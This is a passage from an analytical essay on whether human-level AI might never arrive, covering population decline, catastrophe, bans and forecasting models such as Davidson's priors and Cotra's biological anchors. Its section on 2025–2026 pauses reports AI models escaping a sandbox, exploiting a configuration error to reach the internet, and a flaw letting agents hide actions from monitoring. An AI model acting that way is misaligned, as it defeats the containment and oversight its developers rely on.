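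The problem with comparing those two numbers is that Hanson's formula assumes innovation is proportional to economic output, so a growing economy should innovate more each year. If AI research follows the same rule, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years should cover more in the next twenty, and 380 years is too long. When output doubles every 23.9 years, the last twenty years' output equals about 15 years of output at today's level. The remaining 95% would need nineteen times as much, or about 288 years of output at today's level. In Hanson's main case, all future output adds up to about 254 such years.

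| Distance covered in the last 20 years | Years still needed at a constant pace | Years still needed if the pace rises with the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 131 |
| 5% | 380 | 77 |
| 10% | 180 | 55 |
| 20% | 80 | 35 |

In both columns, a subfield has to finish within Hanson's 73 years. At a constant pace, even a subfield that had covered 20% of the way would fall short. If the pace rises with the economy, a subfield at 5% narrowly misses and one at 10% makes it with time to spare. So the gap between "centuries of work" and "decades of innovation" depends heavily on whether AI progress speeds up as the economy grows. Hanson saw no noticeable acceleration in the areas he knew. Among the experts who answered that question, four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown, but nine answers are too few to settle the question.

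### Whether the poll has held up

AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a larger group in 2016 and used 107 of the replies. The median estimate was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure in Hanson's poll. Much of the difference seems to come from respondents' experience, since Hanson only asked people with at least twenty years in their field.

| Time in the subfield | Replies | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
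|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

One explanation, from Hanson, is that veterans have a better sense of how much work remains. Another is that progress sped up recently. Someone who started in 1990 averages the fast years with many slow ones, and so would give a longer estimate than a newcomer even if both judged current progress equally well. Two-thirds of the respondents did report acceleration. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) offers a simpler possibility, that the small sample happened to draw on slow subfields or on researchers who are hard to impress.

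Enough time has passed to check some of the answers. At Cardie's rate of 20% in twenty years, language processing would have advanced by about 13 percentage points since 2013. Henry Kautz's 2016 answer of 10% for language implies about 5 points since then. In that time, language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to holding long conversations, writing working programs and translating well enough for everyday use. They still make mistakes that people wouldn't, but this seems like more than 5 or 13 percent of the way to human ability.

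Hanson has a better case in robotics. Robots are still clumsy at many ordinary handling tasks, so Dollar's pessimism about grasping may turn out to be more accurate. Human-level AI in the full sense can't arrive until the slowest subfield that matters reaches human level, whereas AI Impacts assumed it arrives when the median subfield does.

Hanson qualified the poll in the 2019 conversation, saying that past experience is a guide only while researchers work with similar tools, problems and incentives. Most of his respondents had spent their twenty years on methods that large neural networks have since replaced. That looks like the kind of change he had in mind, so I would be reluctant to put any weight on the 380-year figure today.

 

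### Jones's empty planet

Even without the poll, a shrinking population might put a ceiling on technology. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the measurements of research productivity described earlier, models this directly. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the idea that people produce new ideas, and asks what happens when there are fewer of them every year. In the version where ideas get harder to find, knowledge grows like this:

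growth rate of knowledge = α × N ÷ A^β

Here N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper also allows for the possibility that doubling the population less than doubles the flow of ideas, which this version leaves out. Suppose the population shrinks at a rate η a year. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that the quantity A^β rises by βαN a year.
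2. A population that starts at N₀ and shrinks at rate η supplies N₀/η person-years over all future time. A^β can therefore rise by at most βαN₀/η.
3. Today's growth rate, g, equals αN₀ ÷ A₀^β, where A₀ is today's knowledge. Dividing the final value of A^β by A₀^β gives 1 + βg/η.

Writing A* for the level that knowledge approaches, the result is:

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

With β = 3, and with g and η both at 1%, this is the cube root of 4, so knowledge, and with it income per person, would never rise above about 1.59 times today's level. With the other set of parameters that Jones considers, the ceiling is about 1.91 times today's level. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, the ceiling would be 2.7 times today's level. He calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

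If the population halves every 60 years, Jones's model with β = 3 and 1% initial growth allows about 43 years' worth of growth at today's rate, the same as Hanson's formula gives for the period after the switch. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the values chosen for β and the initial growth rate.

The ceiling of 1.59 applies to productivity across the whole economy, which grows slowly. The same equation gives much higher ceilings for technologies that improve quickly, such as chips and AI algorithms. The table uses their rates from the discussion of research productivity and assumes that research effort shrinks by 1% a year from now on.

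| Technology | Growth now (continuous rate) | β | Highest level, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide productivity | 1% a year | 3 | 1.59 times |
| Chip density | 35% a year | 0.19 | about 40,000 times |
| AI algorithms | 110% a year | 0.52 | about 2,400 times |

The row for chips doesn't account for physical limits, and the row for algorithms relies on a crude estimate from one company's staff numbers. Still, a ceiling that allows gains this large may well be above what human-level AI requires. Research effort on AI also needn't follow the population. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in four years, while the world's population grew by less than 5%.

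The ceiling on knowledge holds only if the population never stops shrinking. Jones stresses the difference between a small population and a shrinking one. If the population held steady, knowledge in his model would pass 1.59 times today's level after 100 years and double after 233, and it would keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly. A steady population a tenth the size would take ten times as long to reach the same levels, but it would still reach them.

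### Getting more research from fewer people

A shrinking society could put a larger share of its people into research and find talent that it now wastes. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Hanson, however, expects innovation to be lower in Africa, the last region with high fertility.

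Some readers of Overcoming Bias thought better institutions would do more for innovation than extra people. One expected that a world with a tenth of today's population could innovate more than today's world if it supported innovators much better. Hanson had anticipated this argument in his post, noting that attempts to promote innovation have a poor record.

Under the formula, doubling the innovation from each unit of output after the peak would raise Hanson's main case from 73 years' worth of innovation to 92, and a tenfold improvement would raise it to 142. In Jones's model, a tenfold jump in research effort would raise the economy-wide ceiling from 1.59 to 3.1. A one-off gain wouldn't remove the ceiling, because the population would keep halving. But a higher ceiling might be enough, since 142 years' worth of innovation is almost twice what a subfield at 5% would need if AI progress kept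 pace with the economy.

Better schooling probably can't keep compensating for smaller generations. Jones finds that rising skill can sustain growth in a shrinking population only if the same sixteen years of education produce ever larger gains in skill from one generation to the next. He knows of no data that show this.

Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost half its people and then had the Renaissance. The episode shows that a smaller population can be inventive, but Europe's population recovered, so it offers little evidence about a decline that continues for centuries. Jones mentions a grimmer precedent, the isolated people of Tasmania, whose technology declined over thousands of years. The economist who drew attention to that case thought it had limited importance for the world as a whole.

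### Whether the decline would last

Hanson expects the population to grow again eventually. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts several centuries of economic decline, followed by a recovery led by insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. A group of 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish today, would pass eight billion in under 290 years if it doubled every twenty. He compares their rise to that of fertile Christian communities, which came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

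So Hanson's own scenario only delays human-level AI. It supports "never" only if the new majority would never take up research again. He does think such groups would discard many present-day values and innovations, and they lose little by resisting innovation while nobody else is innovating. But nobody knows whether they would still resist it once they numbered in the billions, since groups that grow that large tend to change and some of their children leave.

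Governments could also try to raise birth rates sooner. Hanson believes that large enough payments to parents would work, and that governments could finance them with debt. But he doubts that elites would accept the consequences for things they value, such as gender equality and long schooling. In Jones's model, if governments wait until almost no new ideas are appearing, an extra child adds almost nothing to knowledge, and even a planner who took everyone's interests into account might no longer choose to reverse the population decline.

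Forecasts of fertility over centuries deserve little confidence. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner recalls hearing Paul Ehrlich warn of a population explosion and later seeing the warning proved wrong. He can't find a flaw in the present worries about low fertility. But he thinks rapid progress in AI could lower birth rates by giving people better things to do than raise children, or increase them by making children much easier to raise.

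### Machines instead of missing researchers

AI could make up for the loss of researchers long before it reached human level, and it wouldn't have to improve quickly. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.2% a year. If better tools let each remaining researcher get 1.2% more done every year, total research effort would stay level, and the ceiling in Jones's model would disappear. Over two centuries, the tools would have to make each researcher about ten times as productive.

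In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work can't be made faster, so the whole can speed up at most tenfold. But in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones describes a model in which machines take over more and more tasks without ever taking over all of them, and growth stays steady for centuries. If machines did take over every task, the number of people would no longer limit growth.

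Hanson accepts that AI could prevent the pause, but he thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive before it, calling this one of several "off chances". His main evidence is the poll, which has held up poorly. On any of the projections above, the population keeps growing until at least the 2050s, so the decline can stop human-level AI only if something else has already delayed it until late this century or beyond. Hanson adds that deliberately slowing AI down makes the deadline harder to meet.

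## War, collapse and prohibition

A shrinking population would reduce research over generations, but a war, a collapse of civilisation or a ban could stop it much sooner, even with plenty of researchers left. Chalmers lists both disasters and active prevention as defeaters, but neither would stop human-level AI from ever arriving unless its effects were permanent.

### A war that cut off the supply of chips

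TSMC makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A blockade or an invasion could stop that production within days, and other manufacturers couldn't replace it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years, assuming normal trade. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features on chips.

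Suppose a war destroyed nine-tenths of the world's production of AI chips and the replacement factories took five years to build. If output then grew 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, it would return to its pre-war level two and a half years later. The war would have set the industry back about seven and a half years, or about 12 years if output grew only 40% a year.

The delay to AI could be shorter than this, because chips already installed in data centres elsewhere would keep working for years and researchers could use them to look for better algorithms. Governments at war also pay for technology that might help them win. The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. The delay could be longer if the war ruined the economies that pay for AI, but the survivors wouldn't have to start from nothing, because Samsung and Intel also know how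 to make advanced chips. Such wars would prevent human-level AI forever only if they kept recurring before anyone finished rebuilding, or if one of them destroyed industrial society everywhere.

### Collapse as a permanent pattern

Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local and that other societies carried on. A nuclear war or global environmental disaster could be different because countries now depend so much on one another. Even so, he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

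Recurrent collapse, his name for an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, needs a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation, including those that remember the last collapse and take precautions, but never kills everyone. One candidate comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that societies solve problems by adding bureaucracy and infrastructure until the burden of the extra complexity outweighs its benefits. But societies that understood this could try to simplify themselves, and only one would have to succeed to end the cycle.

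A first collapse would still suggest that another was more likely. The philosopher Will MacAskill gives an example in the online end notes to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. Suppose you are 90% confident that a civilisation at our level has a 1% chance of collapsing in the following century, and 10% confident that the chance is 40%. Overall, you would put the chance of collapse at about 5%. If a collapse happens, you should become 82% confident in the 40% figure, and your estimate of the chance that the rebuilt civilisation also collapses should rise to 33%. Collapses might therefore come in runs, but long runs would be rare. Even if the risk is 40% each time, the probability of ten collapses in a row is about one in ten thousand.

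Bostrom's other pattern is a plateau, in which technology advances somewhat and then stays at the same level for good. He thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might choose to keep everything as it is, which for AI would amount to a permanent ban.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild farming and industry if they had gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return easily, because people in several regions invented it independently once the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. Some historians think that ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of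 cheap coal, high wages and helpful institutions. British methods spread too quickly for anyone else to invent them separately, so the lack of a second case doesn't show that industrialisation is unlikely.

Survivors would have books, which the first industrialists' ancestors mostly lacked. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. MacAskill's notes give a more cautious minimum of 230,000. But people can lose skills even when examples survive. Builders mostly lost the skill of making concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

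After a collapse, the technology for AI would be harder to recover than basic industry. Chip manufacturing depends on much experience that nobody has written down, so a society that had rebuilt its railways and power stations might need many more decades to make a modern processor, even though it would know that such processors were possible.

A fuel shortage seems unlikely to prevent one recovery from collapse, despite the common worry that the first industrial revolution used up the coal that was easy to reach. According to What We Owe The Future, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules in 2010, while people got about 7,400 exajoules from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. The remaining surface coal could therefore in principle power the same development again. Argentina and Brazil also relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas rather than coal early in their industrial development.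 Rodriguez is less sure, however, that there would be enough resources for many recoveries.

Past recoveries are encouraging but don't prove much. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 people before the atomic bomb, and 357,000 by 1955, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. No city could do that after a global collapse. If a disaster killed 99% of the world's population, about 80 million people would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. MacAskill warns against taking too much comfort from this since, by analogy, he weighed twenty kilograms as a healthy six-year-old but would die if his weight dropped to that now.

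### How likely an unrecovered collapse is

MacAskill puts the chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology at around 1%. He is at least 95% confident that people would recover with today's natural resources, but less than 90% confident if they had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of an unrecovered collapse of at most 1 in 2,000 in the first case and somewhat more than 1 in 1,000 in the second. These are personal judgements, and he says others could reasonably hold very different views.

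Rodriguez calculated her estimate in four steps:

1. Industry appeared about 10,000 years after farming. If that was typical, she expects it to take about 10,000 years again. If Britain was so lucky that only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised that soon, she expects about 90,000 years.
2. She guesses how much each advantage or handicap would change the survivors' speed. Resources and leftover machinery multiply it by 0.5 to 1.5, surviving knowledge by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, inherited institutions and values by 5 to 10, and distrust of technology by 0.9 to 1. Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast.
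3. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years if Britain was typical, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it was lucky.
4. She compares these times with the risk of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes 30,000 years on average, the chance that it comes before extinction is 870,000 ÷ (870,000 + 30,000), or about 97%. With the shortest recovery time, it is 99.99%.

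She calls the largest multiplier, for institutions and values, very speculative, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Even if recovery took 300,000 years, as long as our species took to industrialise the first time, people would still have a 74% chance of recovering before they went extinct.

The calculation assumes that survivors will industrialise sooner or later if nothing kills them. It leaves out any barrier that would keep them at a low level indefinitely, which is the kind an argument for "never" needs. It also leaves out weapons that the survivors might build on the way. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

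MacAskill thinks it much more likely that the world will stagnate without a catastrophe. He gives a 35% chance that economic growth will slow towards stagnation this century, mainly because ideas are getting harder to find and the population will shrink. The forecaster Eli Lifland, replying in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, gives 5%. They differ mostly because Lifland gives an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which leaves at most 20% for stagnation.

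Lifland puts the chance of stagnation at 5%, but he assumes that AI will probably arrive first, so using his figure as evidence that stagnation won't prevent human-level AI would be circular. He puts the chance at 25% in worlds without transformative AI, and calculates that MacAskill's figures imply about 52%. By either estimate, stagnation is a serious possibility if AI is late.

They also disagree about how long stagnation would last. MacAskill suggests that even if stagnation has a 90% chance of ending within a couple of centuries, a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years makes the average over a thousand years. Lifland's average is about 600 years, and he puts the chance of at least ten thousand years below 2%. Both expect stagnation to end eventually, so human-level AI would arrive very late. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI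 within three to five years, so his 35% estimate may no longer reflect his view.

### What a permanent ban would need

Enough people would first have to want a permanent ban. According to Bostrom, the ban would then have to cover every country and underground group and last for tens of thousands of years. Rodriguez doubts that, even after a catastrophe blamed on technology, every group of survivors would keep refusing its benefits for centuries.

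Rival governments would also need to check that the others were complying. They could probably do this today for the largest projects, because inspectors could count the chips and satellites could find the data centres. It would be much harder to find out what a program in a permitted data centre was doing, or to stop researchers from sharing an idea.

Inspection gets harder as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that human-level AI would cost $100 billion to develop with today's technology, and that a ban prevented anyone from trying. The table shows how long the price would take to fall to $1 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. The first two rows use the rates of improvement given earlier for chips and algorithms.

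| What continues under the ban | Yearly gain per dollar | Years until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips and better algorithms | 4.2-fold | 8 |
| Better chips only | 1.4-fold | 34 |
| A little progress in either | 5% | 236 |

A ban that covered only large training runs might therefore work for one or a few decades. To work for longer, it would have to hold back chip design and algorithm research too, including work unrelated to human-level AI.

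Bostrom observes that enforcing a ban through worldwide surveillance, or through technology for changing what people want, might itself transform the human condition. A government that tried to monitor every computer on Earth would also want very capable AI to help, and the best system might be close to the human-level AI it was trying to prevent.

Even a well-enforced ban could fail eventually. With a 99% chance of surviving each decade, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A lapse would only have to last long enough for someone to finish the work. The best hope for a permanent ban is probably a world government that never changes its values. MacAskill thinks some lasting lock-in of values is more than 80% likely if civilisation survives, but he mainly discusses it as something advanced AI would make possible.

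### Technologies that governments have held back

Governments have restrained several technologies for decades, with mixed success.

| Technology | Restraint | What has helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Treaty against their spread, in force since 1970 | Bomb material is hard to make, inspectors can monitor it, and allies offer protection | Nine countries have them |
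| Biological weapons | Treaty ban since 1975 | They are hard to aim and control, and most people find them abhorrent | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Treaty ban since 1997 | Inspections, and limited value against prepared troops | Syria used them |
| Blinding lasers | Treaty ban agreed in 1995 | Armies can use lasers that dazzle people temporarily | No major failure |
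| Human cloning and gene-edited babies | Laws in many countries | Medical risk, moral objections and little demand | A Chinese scientist announced gene-edited babies in 2018 |

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison for a ban on human-level AI, because AI chips, like bomb material, come from a few large and expensive plants. But five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, so it could only limit further spread. A ban on human-level AI would have to prevent the first one from being built. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with considerable help from spies. An AI program would be easier to steal, since a spy could copy it. Building an AI of a given ability has also become four times cheaper every year, which is not true of enriching uranium.

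Countries have given up less by accepting the other restraints. Rodriguez can't think of a technology that every country has banned and that has no working substitute. Countries would give up much more by banning human-level AI, because any machine that could do all the same work would itself be human-level AI. Lifland expects that if growth stalled, some countries would set aside their taboos on cloning and genetic enhancement to gain an advantage.

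A society that holds back from a technology on its own also has little effect on what the rest of the world does. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 copies of books, while European presses printed a billion.

### The pauses of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI should cross. The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. This came closer to a ban than most such appeals, but it set conditions for lifting the prohibition and did not cover systems that only matched people.

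AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that one kind of training had stopped for two weeks and that the company had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

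OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

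The episode also suggests that a ban would be hard to verify. The Straits Times reported that in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. International inspectors would probably have less access to the computers they inspected than OpenAI has to its own, and they would have to catch people who were trying to deceive them.

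Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, AP reported, and the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September was voluntary.

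If everyone agreed to Amodei's two-year delay, a forecast of human-level AI in 2050 would move to 2052. The delay would also leave two more years in which a catastrophe could happen first, but this adds very little to the case for "never". Spread evenly over the rest of the century, MacAskill's 1% risk of a fall to preindustrial technology comes to about 0.026% for two years. If 5% to 10% of such collapses were permanent, the delay would raise the chance that human-level AI never arrives by about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 40,000.

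## How forecasting models put a number on "never"

Catastrophes and bans account for only part of the probability of "never". To estimate all of it, a forecaster needs a model of how human-level AI might arrive. Some forecasters start from the long record of failed attempts to build it, some from the compute it might need, and some from a list of everything that has to go right. Most of them wanted to predict when it would arrive, so readers usually have to work out the probability of "never" from whatever probability isn't assigned to a date. In some models, an assumption fixes that probability before any evidence is considered.

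### Laplace's rule

In a famous puzzle, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has a fixed chance of happening each day, and that all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any evidence. His rule of succession follows:

chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

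*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI, and the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

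The same cancellation gives a chance of 65 ÷ (65 + *m*) that AGI still hasn't arrived after *m* more years. That chance falls to a half after 65 years, to 10% after 585 years and to 1% after 6,435 years, and it approaches zero as *m* grows. The rule therefore gives "never" a probability of zero. This result comes from Laplace's starting assumption, not from evidence about AI. Laplace treated every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a chance of exactly 0 no weight, and no run of failures can give it any.

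### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson mainly objects that the rule is far too optimistic at the start. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is:

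1 ÷ (N + *n*/*v*)

Here *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the starting chance is 1/100 and a hundred years of failure follow. With *v* = 1 the chance falls to 1/200, but with *v* = 10 it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses *v* = 1.

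N matters much more. Davidson tries to estimate it by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals, including eleven that scientific fields reached after a median of 75 years. In a toy example, he supposes that a serious field has at least a 5% chance of reaching its main goal in its first fifty years, which requires a first-year chance above about 1/950. Changes to work as large as those AGI would bring seem to happen less than once a century, which suggests a chance below 1/100. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak. A first-year chance of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within 299 years.

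This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each trial is a calendar year. Davidson gets higher figures if each trial is instead a 1% increase in all the research ever done, or in the compute of the largest training run, because both were growing quickly. His weighted average is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He regards 5% and 35% as reasonable bounds for 2100.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the framework useless because AI research had no clear-cut first trial whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in the trials. They are a way to express a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take, and anyone who dislikes "1/300 in the first year" can ask whether a 50% chance within 300 years sounds right.

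### Adding a chance that AGI is impossible

Like Laplace's rule, all of these priors make AGI certain to arrive eventually, provided that people keep increasing their efforts. Davidson allows for "never" by assigning some probability, 10% in his central estimate, to AGI being impossible. Each year of failure then raises that probability a little, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely if it isn't.

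Suppose the first-year chance is 1/300 if AGI is possible. The chance of seventy failures in a row, from 1956 to 2026, is then 299/369, or about 81%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that AGI is impossible is now:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.81) ≈ 0.12

Seventy years of failure have moved it from 10% to 12%. The size of the change depends on how soon the forecaster expected success.

| First-year chance, if AGI is possible | Chance of 70 failures, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, starting from 10% |
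|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 11% | 49% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 89% |

The table shows that only someone who was sure in 1956 that AGI would come quickly has good reason to argue, as people sometimes do, that it must be impossible because researchers have tried for so long. Davidson instead finds the large jumps in the lower rows implausible, and takes them as a reason not to start with such a high chance of early success.

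So a forecaster who uses this method and answers "12%" is mostly repeating the 10% they started with. Even a thousand years of failure would raise the figure only to about 33%.

If each calendar year from 2026 counts as a trial, the same inputs give a 15% probability of AGI by 2100, 73% for AGI after 2100, and 12% for "never".

The 12% also covers only one way AGI might never arrive. Davidson assumes in his priors that research continues and that the effort put into it keeps growing. If research stopped for good after another 300 years, the chance that AGI hadn't arrived by then would be 369/669, or about 55%, even if it were possible.

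The method's greatest weakness is how little evidence it uses. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has been told only how much research and computing went into AI, and that AGI hasn't arrived, and asks what that person should believe. The answer would be the same whether today's systems could write working programs or could barely add. Davidson offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and there is much more of that evidence now than in 2021.

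### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, did use evidence about AI. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could have that effect by working alongside people, so it would not need to reach human level.

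As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She based her estimate on the human brain. There are several ways to count the computation that went into making one, so she weighted six of them, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | Typical requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
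| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
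| More than any of these suggests | not estimated | 10% |

The three rows for brain-sized networks differ because each training example takes far more computation when the network has to wait longer for feedback on its performance.

Cotra then estimated how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, down to a limit that varied between anchors, and that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

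The resulting chance that the compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 46% for 2050. Cotra rounded the exact median, 2052, to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### What the missing 22% means

Unlike Laplace's rule, this model contains both a required level and something like a ceiling, which can be roughly calculated. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and would buy 10²³ after a millionfold fall in price. One per cent of American output was about $200 billion and might be five times as much by 2100. Spending that much at the lower price would buy a training run of about 10³⁵ operations, enough for the first four anchors in the table. Better algorithms would have to reduce the operations needed by a factor of a hundred to reach the fifth anchor and a factor of a million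 to reach the sixth.

The 22% of the forecast in which nobody can afford the compute by 2100 therefore comes mostly from the bottom of the table, where the requirement is enormous or unknown. Cotra's calculation ends in 2100, so this is not the probability of "never". Economic growth alone would continue to raise the amount developers could spend after that, and the seventh row has no upper limit, so nobody can say how much of its 10% covers requirements that would eventually become affordable.

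The 22% isn't quite the probability of "not by 2100" either. Having enough compute doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it successfully, and the model leaves out wars, regulation and other outside shocks. But researchers may also find a route to transformative AI that doesn't depend on enlarging the networks of 2020. According to Hadshar, Cotra thought the possibility of other routes mattered more for distant dates, so the model would understate the chance of transformative AI by late in the century.

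Hadshar also reports results using affordability estimates from superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting political and economic events over shorter periods. With Cotra's weights on the anchors unchanged, the chance of affordable compute falls to about 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, which leaves a 39% chance that it is still unaffordable in 2100, instead of 22%. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* traces the difference mainly to slower growth in spending on training. The extra 17 percentage points are therefore mostly a reason to expect AI late, and none of them come from AI being harder to build.

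The blogger Nostalgebraist objected more generally that Cotra's result depends on assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper. If it gets cheaper without limit, people will eventually be able to afford any amount, even enough to rerun evolution. Laplace's rule has the same problem, and Cotra avoids it only by capping each of her trends. But she had little evidence for where the caps should be. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 reassessment by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that she used single values for uncertain trends. For "never", the uncertainty about the caps matters most, because a cap a thousand times higher or lower would change whether the computing some anchors require ever becomes affordable.

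### How the forecast has aged

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that AI would be transformative once it could do most AI research. She put the chance of its arrival at 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply that, if it hasn't yet arrived, the chance is about 6% a year in the late 2030s but only about 2% a year in the 2040s, because spending could no longer grow so fast by then.

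Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model has held up but that one number, the growth rate of effective compute, was badly wrong. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of by 30%. She had taken a rate from a study of image recognition, where researchers had probably already made the easy improvements, and then lowered it. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Davidson published an updated model in 2023 with a median of 2043. John Crox reran it with newer data from Epoch AI and got 2030.

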